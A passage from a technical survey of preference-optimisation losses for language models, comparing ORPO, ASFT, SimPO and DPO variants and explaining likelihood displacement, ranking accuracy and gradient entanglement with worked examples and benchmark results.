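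The loss saturates at a smaller probability gap with odds than with a probability ratio. When the chosen response has probability 0.6, L_OR falls to 0.1 once the rejected response's probability reaches 0.136, whereas with a probability ratio it would have to reach 0.063. The paper's claim is therefore right about where the loss stops pushing the two probabilities apart, but wrong about how that push starts. For unpredictable responses, using odds instead of probabilities makes little difference.

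An ablation in the paper supports the first part of this claim. It compared the two ratios by training on UltraFeedback with the same hyperparameters. With the probability ratio, the average token log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.018. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The comparison did not equalise the scale of the two ratios, so it cannot show whether a suitable β would have had the same effect as switching to odds.

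### ORPO's results in 2024

*ORPO* justifies adding a preference term to SFT by showing that SFT on chosen responses alone can make rejected responses more likely too. This happened with a 350-million-parameter OPT model fine-tuned on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, because both kinds of response are dialogue in a similar style. With ORPO at λ = 1, the log-probability of the chosen responses followed about the same path as under SFT, while that of the rejected responses fell.

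λ had a different effect in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback. At λ = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely, but the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1, both became less likely while the gap between them grew, a case of likelihood displacement. The gradient explains why a small λ barely affects rejected responses. If both responses have a p of 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the full loss pushes log p(y_w) up with a weight of 1.1 and log p(y_l) down with a weight of 0.1.

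On MT-Bench, 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades, the λ = 1 version did worse than the λ = 0.1 version at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better at roleplay, humanities and STEM questions. The paper attributes this to the λ = 1 version adapting too closely to the chosen responses.

ORPO's main results were good for the time. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with ORPO won 9.4% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, while the official 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model won 7.7%. Against DPO on HH-RLHF, as judged by a reward model, ORPO won 42% of comparisons with a 125-million-parameter model, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion. A later section covers the paper's measurements of output diversity.

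### ASFT

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, also start from odds but give each response its own term. Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) replaces L_OR with

L_ASFT = −log p(y_w) − log(1 − p(y_l))

and, like ORPO, adds the result to the SFT loss. This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with p as the predicted probability that a response is a chosen one. Gorbatovski and colleagues show how it relates to ORPO's preference term:

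L_OR = L_ASFT + log[ p(y_w)(1 − p(y_l)) + p(y_l)(1 − p(y_w)) ]

The expression in square brackets is never greater than one, so L_OR is never greater than L_ASFT. The difference matters most when the rejected response is already unlikely. If p is 0.3 for the chosen response and 0.001 for the rejected one, L_OR is 0.002 and provides almost no training signal, while L_ASFT is 1.2 and still raises the probability of the chosen response.

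Wang and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry losses such as DPO's lower the rejected response's probability faster than they raise the chosen one's, and that ASFT balances the two. They differentiate with respect to the probabilities. With respect to log p, ASFT raises the chosen response with a constant weight of 1 and lowers the rejected one with a weight equal to its odds. That weight falls from 0.67 at p = 0.4 to 0.04 at p = 0.04, so ASFT approaches plain SFT as the rejected response becomes unlikely.

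In their main test, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback and measured win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical prompts. ASFT scored 32.5%, DPO 31.8% and ORPO 28.4%. ASFT's 0.7-point lead over DPO is too small to mean much on 500 prompts. They also report that ASFT made more errors in mathematical reasoning than other methods.

### SimPO and length normalisation

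Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the same length-normalised p but compare probabilities directly:

L_SimPO = −log σ( β [ log p(y_w) − log p(y_l) ] − γ )

Because of the constant offset γ, the chosen response's p must exceed the rejected response's before the expression inside the sigmoid reaches zero. With β = 2 and γ = 1, it must be 1.65 times as large. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

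These values of β look large only because they apply to an average over tokens, as in Apertus 1.5's length-normalised stage. One dataset used in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* has a median response length of 364.5 tokens, and at that length SimPO's recommended range corresponds to a DPO coefficient of only 0.005 to 0.007.

The target distribution is correspondingly sharp. If raters disagree about two responses of n tokens each and γ is zero, the loss is lowest when the ratio of their whole-response probabilities equals the preference odds to the power n/β, with no reference ratio in the formula. For 100-token responses and β = 2, the exponent is 50, so a 60% preference (odds of 1.5) gives a ratio of about 640 million.

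The offset γ sharpens contested preferences further. For a 60% preference, the loss is minimised when β [log p(a) − log p(b)] is 0.41 if γ is 0, and 0.73 if γ is 1. Without an offset, a value of 0.73 would correspond to a preference of about 67%.

Without a reference model, a loss on summed log-probabilities has a strong length bias. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 4 to the total for a 400-token response but only 1 for a 100-token response, so the loss falls fastest when the model assigns more probability to the kinds of tokens found in long chosen responses. Dividing the sum by length makes the gain 0.01 in both cases.

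Meng and colleagues removed each component of the loss in turn and tested the effect on two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. "Base" is a model they had fine-tuned themselves, and "Instruct" is an existing chat model. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Loss | Base (%) | Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
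| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

SimPO without length normalisation generated long, repetitive text. Its average token log-probability had a rank correlation of 0.82 with response length, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. DPO falls in between because subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes some of the length effect.

Other results suggest the damage depends on the setup. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* also tested SimPO without length normalisation on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral Instruct model and reports a score of 30.5%, compared with 20.3% for DPO. The two experiments probably differed in tuning or data, but normalisation does not seem to be necessary in every case.

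A loss can also use both a reference model and length normalisation. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes LN-DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the response's length. It replaces SimPO's constant γ with β times the reference model's gap in average per-token log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, so the offset varies by pair. In the *RainbowPO* tests, adding length normalisation to DPO shortened the average response at every β tested.

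Meng and colleagues also argue that SimPO matches generation better than DPO does. Among the training pairs that DPO's implied reward ranked correctly, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability almost half the time. This is a difference between the losses, but it is less clearly a fault of DPO, because only some search methods rank candidates by average log-probability. Ordinary sampling draws each token from the model's distribution and never compares that average across responses.

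### Comparing the losses under one procedure

The SimPO paper reports that SimPO outperformed both DPO and ORPO, scoring 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, against 40.3% for DPO and 28.5% for ORPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that differences in training procedure caused much of the variation in such comparisons, so they tested eight losses with the same two training stages, SFT followed by preference training.

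For this they removed the SFT term from ORPO and ASFT. They measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback, again using length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Procedure | ORPO (%) | ASFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, with the SFT term | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT first, SFT term kept | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT first, SFT term removed | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO scored 23.4% in the same experiment. The SimPO team had started ORPO from an SFT model and kept its SFT term, as in the second row. This may explain much of ORPO's poor result there.

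Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the SFT term is redundant because L_ASFT and L_OR both already contain −log p(y_w). This holds for L_ASFT, but in L_OR the additional logarithm approaches log p(y_w) as the rejected response becomes unlikely, which cancels the −log p(y_w) term. ORPO's improvement without the SFT term is therefore more likely to come from separating SFT and preference learning into stages than from removing a duplicate term.

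They also multiplied the log-odds in both losses by a coefficient β, which is in effect 1 in the original versions. In the main experiments, tuning β added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on Llama 3.1 8B. They tried at least six values of β for every loss, with up to four learning rates.

The eight losses differ in two main ways. Some score a response by its log-ratio to the reference model and others by its log-odds, while SimPO uses log p, which amounts to having a uniform reference. The second difference is between pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two scores, and pointwise losses, which have a separate term for each. Besides ASFT, the pointwise group contains three relatives of DPO: noise contrastive alignment (NCA), calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) and a version of anchored preference optimisation (APO-Zero). These are the best results for Llama 3.1 8B after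 SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback:

| Loss | Comparison | Score | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | Log-odds | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | Reference ratio | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | Log p | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| DPO | Pairwise | Reference ratio | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| NCA | Pointwise | Reference ratio | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Reference ratio | 23.2 | 15.2 |
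| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Reference ratio | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Log-odds | 20.8 | 13.5 |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, the pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points higher. None of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four gives a larger difference, so p = 1/70 ≈ 0.014, the lowest value this permutation test can produce. Log-odds gave both the best pairwise result and the worst pointwise one, so using odds had no consistent advantage.

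The same ordering appeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and with Qwen 2.5 14B on mathematics problems, which can be scored without an AI judge. Differences between the groups were small or inconsistent for the smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When the 3B model summarised Reddit posts, an easier task, every loss except ASFT won more than 90% of comparisons.

The comparison between odds and reference ratios is confounded because ORPO, ASFT and SimPO normalise by length and have no reference model, while the other five losses use a reference model and do not normalise by length. The comparison between pairwise and pointwise losses is also confounded, because the pointwise group includes Cal-DPO, which contains a DPO-style pairwise term. ORPO and ASFT provide a better test of pairwise against pointwise losses because they use the same log-odds, and they ended 7.4 points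 apart. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise losses from two other scores. On the mathematics problems with the 14B model, the pairwise version was better by 2.4 points for one score and 0.9 for the other.

The proposed explanation for the advantage of pairwise losses is that pointwise losses also depend on the average score of all responses to a prompt. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise one. When p is 0.3 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one, raising both log-odds by the same small amount lowers ASFT's preference term, whereas at 0.8 and 0.6, reducing both lowers it. Pointwise training may therefore use some of a model's capacity to correct for how predictable the responses to each prompt are, leaving less for ranking them.

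A toy experiment supports this. The team trained tiny networks to rank pairs, with or without an artificial bias that raised both scores for some prompts. Without the bias, all the losses did equally well. With it, pairwise losses did clearly better in networks with three hidden units, but not in networks with more than four. This matches the small differences seen on very easy and very hard tasks, though results from such small networks may not carry over to an 8-billion-parameter language model.

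### What replaces the reference model

In the original ORPO, the SFT term anchors the policy to the chosen responses rather than to the starting model. With one chosen response per prompt and an unrestricted policy, the minimum of the loss puts all the probability on that response, whereas DPO's minimum can give it very little. Removing the SFT term, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did, removes this anchor.

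SimPO's loss has no reference model to keep the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on chosen responses, still stayed fairly small and fell as β rose. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of pretrained models. They also warn that, without explicit regularisation, a model could in principle degenerate despite a low loss.

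*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives a theoretical optimum for SimPO by replacing the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus of α times the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)/α), and DPO's derivation gives a loss on α times the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The new objective is equivalent to RLHF with a uniform reference model, since the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy. At the optimum, gibberish and fluent text with the same reward would be equally likely. SimPO models write fluently because training starts from a fluent model and stops long before reaching that optimum.

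Length normalisation can be derived from the theory if one divides the entropy bonus by response length, as Çağatan and Akgün do in their own reinforcement learning experiments. The result is SimPO's normalised difference plus α(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|). For responses of 200 and 400 tokens and α = 2, the extra term is only 0.005. Çağatan and Akgün instead treat both length normalisation and the offset γ as practical additions that the theory does not supply, and the offset still needs another explanation.

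*RainbowPO* interprets the offset as a substitute for the reference model. SimPO is identical to length-normalised DPO with an imaginary reference whose per-token gap is γ/β in favour of the chosen response in every pair. No actual model could have this gap when two raters label the same pair in opposite ways, because it would have to favour each response over the other. In support of the interpretation, adding an offset to DPO, which already has a reference model, steadily lowered its score. Çağatan and Akgün found that the real reference model's gap stayed within a narrow range during DPO training of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, so a constant might replace it. But they plotted batch averages, which hide the variation between pairs.

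SimPO's offline stability does not carry over to online training. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using reinforcement learning with the length-normalised entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with a KL penalty worked well, all three models quickly began to exploit the reward model. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8B model never beat its SFT starting point, even at half that rate.

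They attribute the failure to the lack of any pull back towards the reference model. The entropy bonus for a response grows as its probability shrinks, so it can reward further drift. Reversing the sign of the bonus stabilised the 1B model at the higher learning rate but did not fix the 2.8B one. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

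A reference model may make tuning easier even in offline training. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that losses with a reference model were generally less sensitive to the ratio of learning rate to β. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO's best configuration scored 28.3% on AlpacaEval 2, but its top three averaged only 25.7%. DPO's best scored 26.8%, and its top three averaged 26.2%. SimPO's scores were as consistent as DPO's, although they tried only one learning rate for it on this model. DPO and IPO also outperformed the other losses when SFT used only 1 to 5% of the UltraChat data. With 10%, nearly all the losses came within 5% of their full-data scores.

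## Why preferred responses can lose probability

DPO often lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses in its training data, even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses.

### One pair fixes one difference

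Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −52. After training with β = 0.1, the policy gives them −55 and −80. The log-probability gap has grown from 2 to 25, so the margin is 23, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.096. But the chosen response is now e⁵, or about 148, times less likely than before. A policy with log-probabilities of −45 and −70 would have the same loss, but would make the chosen response about 148 times more likely than at the start.

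Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, call the problem under-specified, since each pair supplies one equation for two unknown probabilities.

The two responses started with a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so losing all of it would, by itself, leave every other response practically unchanged. But the effect on other responses also depends on how the loss of 5 nats is spread over the tokens. Each of 100 token probabilities could drop by 5%, or a single token could fall from 0.5 to 0.003 while the other 99 stay the same. In the second case, almost half of the probability at that step moves to other tokens, which changes the probabilities of all responses that begin the same way. The model also uses the same weights for other prompts, so the effect can reach well beyond this pair of responses.

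In an example from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026), the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only training label prefers B to A. If training ends with B twice as likely as A, the policy's probabilities might be 0.23, 0.47 and 0.30, or they might be 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The loss is the same for both, but in the second case most of the probability has gone to C, which appears in no comparison. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports this pattern in experiments where the chosen responses gained probability at first, then both chosen and rejected responses lost it to unseen ones. The effect was milder when the model had written both responses.

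### Experiments with one-token answers

Earlier explanations attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested for it in a setting without most of these factors. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and the answer was a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one prompt. The table gives the preferred answer's probability before training and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

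| Model | Preference | Chosen answer's probability | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
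| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

The probability of the preferred response fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every setting. Results were similar with IPO and for models that had skipped SFT.

How far a preferred response's probability falls is a poor guide to the harm done. Llama's probability of answering "Yes" fell almost to zero, but it moved to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, so the model still agreed with the statement. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" caused catastrophic displacement, because the model came to agree even though both responses expressed disagreement.

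### Why similar responses are a problem

The logit of each possible next token is the inner product of a hidden embedding, which represents the text so far, and the token's unembedding vector. Training on a pair of one-token responses moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding vector minus the rejected token's. This also increases the logit of any other token whose unembedding vector points in that direction.

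In a simplified example where each token's vector has a single coordinate, "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, which points towards "Yes". Moving the hidden embedding two units in that direction changes the three logits by +2, −2 and −4. If the model started with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", it ends with 0.13, 0.86 and 0.001. "No" has gone from 17 times as likely as "Never" to 126 times, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes". Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but whatever the chosen and rejected tokens have in common still cancels out of the difference, and the remainder may have little to do with what made the chosen answer right.

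For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise them in a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the hidden embeddings along the chosen and rejected responses separately, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, but they aren't free in a real network, so the score had to be tested empirically.

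In one experiment, researchers scored every pair in UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model, the chosen responses lost more probability as the score increased. They gained probability in the low-scoring groups. Edit distance, which measures how similar the two texts look, did not predict these changes. However, the score partly reflects length, since the rejected response is often the longer one in high-scoring pairs.

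### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe prompts in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses per prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one.

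| Model | Refusal rate before DPO (%) | Refusal rate after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4 | 33.4 |

These rates are for the training prompts, and held-out prompts showed similar drops. The data was not designed to teach anything else, such as helpfulness, that could explain the fall. But for more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the task was like teaching the model to prefer "No" over "Never", only with longer responses. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and compliant responses became more likely.

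Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates and raised them instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with larger subsets the drop returned. DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models.

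Pairs in which both responses refused or both complied tended to have high scores, so much of the filter's benefit may come from removing comparisons that carry no information about whether to refuse. A developer could probably get some of that benefit by dropping those pairs without computing any embeddings. Training only on pairs with two compliant responses also lowered the refusal rates, about as much as training on the full data.

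### When displacement does little harm

DPO improves many models despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues infer that the effect is often benign in general instruction-following. Im and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that a few tokens account for much of the fall in a chosen response's probability. They compared the log-probability of each token in the chosen responses before and after DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the token that fell most in each response typically lost about 10 nats.

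When one token accounts for most of a 5-nat loss, the effect on the model's output depends on which token it is. Losing the first word of a refusal changes the whole answer, while losing an odd word that the model would rarely have written anyway makes no practical difference. Sequence log-probabilities don't distinguish these cases, so a developer has to look at samples from the trained model.

### A penalty that covers only the labelled responses

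The original derivation of DPO starts from an objective whose KL penalty covers every possible response. Asadi and colleagues show that a much weaker objective leads to the same loss. It keeps the penalty only for the responses in the data, S:

average reward − β × Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), with the sum over y in S

A full KL divergence is never negative, but this partial sum can be. If t is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), each response contributes π_ref(y) × t log t, and t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Lowering the probability of a labelled response therefore reduces the penalty until that probability reaches about 37% of its reference value.

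The optimum follows from setting the derivatives to zero. If some probability remains outside the data, it all goes to the best response there, with reward M, and each labelled response gets

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( (r(y) − M) / β ) / e

Dividing this formula for one labelled response by the same formula for another cancels M and e and leaves the pairwise identity of ordinary DPO, so the loss is the same. But any labelled response whose reward is no higher than M falls to at most 1/e of its reference probability, whether raters chose it or not. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have rewards of 1 and 0, each has a reference probability of 0.3, M is 1 and β is 1. The chosen response drops to 0.11 and the rejected one to 0.04, and the remaining 0.85 goes to a response that no rater compared. A prompt usually has two labelled responses out of a vast number of possible ones, so at least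 one unlabelled response is probably as good as the chosen one.

The result proves that the DPO loss does not enforce a penalty outside the data, but not that training moves toward this second optimum. In practice, DPO stays closer to the reference model than the weak objective requires. When Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and sampled 32 responses per test prompt, a larger β still gave a smaller KL divergence. They suggest that training puts little pressure on the probabilities of responses very unlike the labelled ones.

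In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) replace t log t with other functions. To avoid this kind of displacement, the function must have its minimum at t = 1 or above. They chose (log t)²/2, whose minimum is at t = 1. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, the coefficient for each response is β/t, so it doubles when the response's probability falls to half its reference value.

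In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and with SquaredPO. DPO's summaries beat the starting model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch but only 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's win rate stayed near 51% throughout. Among chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. The experiment links displacement to overtraining in this one setup, though both could result from the policy moving too far from the starting model.

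### The optimum with full coverage

A chosen response can lose probability even when there are enough comparisons to link all responses, which fixes every probability and not just one ratio. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raters usually prefer the middle response to the first. Its optimal probability is still lower than its reference probability of 0.3, falling to 0.29 when β = 1 and to 0.00007 when β = 0.1. A response gains probability only if its exp(r/β) is higher than the reference model's average of that quantity. When β is small, almost only the highest-reward responses meet this condition.

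A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore not an error in itself. With full coverage, the lost probability goes to better responses, and the best response never loses any. With only one pair per prompt, the training loss does not ensure that better responses gain the probability. Pan and colleagues conclude that without enough coverage, DPO cannot promote good behaviour however low the training loss gets. Good responses outside the data may still gain probability through generalisation, as the benign cases above show, but the training loss does not favour them over bad ones.

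DPO can raise the likelihood of chosen responses, although *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes work that concludes DPO must lower it. That conclusion is based on the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the reference model. This average equals minus the KL divergence from the reference to the policy, so it is negative for any policy that has changed. But it covers everything the reference model might write, so it can be negative even when training raises the probability of the particular responses that raters chose.

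### Constraining the pair

Asadi and colleagues' remedy, C2-DPO, adds a penalty when the two labelled responses move in the same direction. One version penalises the square of the sum of their log-ratios to the reference. In the opening example, the log-ratios are −5 and −28. Squaring their sum gives 1,089, and multiplying by the paper's weight of 0.0002 gives a penalty of 0.22, more than twice the remaining DPO loss. The alternative with log-probabilities of −45 and −70 has a penalty of 0.03.

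Another version keeps the sum of the two probabilities constant. The chosen response can then gain at most the probability that the rejected one started with. In the example, the chosen response's probability can rise by at most 14%, so nearly all of a large margin must still come from lowering the rejected response's probability.

Asadi and colleagues tested four variants on the Zephyr model and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare answers to 200 held-out prompts. All four beat DPO, and the log-ratio versions did best. The log-ratio penalty also improved on DPO for a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model.

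Im and colleagues combine a similar constraint with length-normalised probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method scored 25.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, against 21.7% for DPO. Its average score on seven general benchmarks rose by 3.0 points, while DPO's fell by 3.3. Adding an SFT term to DPO cut the AlpacaEval score to 4.1%, so keeping the probability of chosen responses from falling does not guarantee better answers.

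Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, limit how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. Their bounded DPO (BDPO) replaces that response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

λ × π(y_l) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(y_l)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to the margin. Any further gain must come from raising the chosen response's probability. In the opening example, the effective margin would be −5 + 0.69 = −4.3, and the loss would rise from 0.69 to 0.93.

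This also guarantees that the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability, or half of it at λ = 0.5, as long as the loss for the pair stays at or below its starting value. The proof covers a single pair, so when training lowers the average loss over many pairs, the guarantee doesn't apply to any pair whose loss rises above its starting value. The loss for a single pair is lowest when all the probability is on the chosen response, which solves the under-specification but makes the target extreme.

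Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback to exaggerate the training dynamics. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, while BDPO raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. They also tested instruction-following on IFEval after ordinary training.

| Loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
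|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 |

BDPO also scored higher on grade-school mathematics with the small model, 30.0% to 27.5%. The gains are consistent but small, and each comes from a single run. The next section covers other changes to the loss that act on the gradient more directly, such as *DPO-Shift* (2025), which scales down the rejected response's term.

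### Ranking accuracy

A chosen response can also gain probability and remain less likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models in its tests scored below 60% on common datasets.

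On the AlpacaFarm validation set, Zephyr 7B DPO and Tulu 2 DPO 7B both ranked 42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Length is part of the reason, since raters tend to choose longer responses. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the figures to 54% and 53%. At the exact DPO optimum, ranking accuracy without that correction would be at least 90% for both models across the tested range of β.

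DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking. In training runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings when validation loss reached its lowest point. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

If the reference model's log-probability is higher by c for the rejected response, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, a reference gap of 4.3 requires an achievable loss of 0.50, but a gap of 20 requires 0.13 and a gap of 50 requires 0.007. Gaps of dozens of nats are common between whole responses, so for many pairs training would have to continue far past the point of overfitting.

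### Prediction relative to the reference

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that raw probability doesn't show what DPO predicts. The loss treats each pair of responses as a yes-or-no prediction problem, and the policy's prediction is the response whose probability has grown more, or shrunk less, relative to the reference model. They call the accuracy of these predictions contextual preference accuracy.

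Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the chosen one, and training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 5 nats and lowers the rejected one's by 5. The rejected response is still e¹⁰ times as likely, so ranking accuracy counts the pair as an error. Contextual preference accuracy counts it as correct, because the ratio moved toward the chosen response. Low ranking accuracy therefore does not show that DPO has failed to learn the preferences.

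The loss does limit how far this relative accuracy can fall below the best possible. Wills and colleagues use a standard result from classification theory to show that the shortfall is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. If the average loss is within 0.005 of the lowest that any predictor could reach, accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best.

DPO may be unable to get that close, however large the model, because under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds around any cycle of three responses must sum to zero. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each three times in four. The log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are then 1.10, 1.10 and −1.10, which sum to 1.10. Wills and colleagues call the average square of this sum over random triples the triangle-curl, and prove that it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Gopalan and colleagues'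 example in an earlier section concerned policies with too few parameters, but adding parameters does not reduce triangle-curl, because it is a property of the raters' preferences.

The loss of accuracy can still be small. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit predicts preferences of 68%, 68% and 82% instead of 75% each, but it still predicts the majority's choice in every pair. If the majority preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), no fit can predict all three choices correctly.

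Wills and colleagues accept that both responses may lose probability even when the relative prediction is correct, so their measure does not directly indicate the quality of generated text. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* defends ranking accuracy by arguing that users sample from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference. But ranking accuracy is also an unreliable guide to quality. During DPO on the Pythia model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Once the weights had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

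## How each update moves probability, and attempts to steer it

The DPO loss allows the chosen response to lose probability, but whether it does in a given run depends on how each gradient step changes the network. Two mechanisms can lower that probability. Gradient entanglement arises because the chosen and rejected responses depend on the same weights. In the squeezing effect, pushing down one unlikely token can lower many others too, because of the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities.

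### Gradient entanglement

Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, and g_l the same gradient for the rejected response. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss, with learning rate η, changes the weights by

C × (g_w − g_l), where C = ηβσ(−βΔ)

For a small step, the change in any quantity is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights. This gives

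change in log π(y_w) ≈ C × ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l )

change in log π(y_l) ≈ C × ( g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² )

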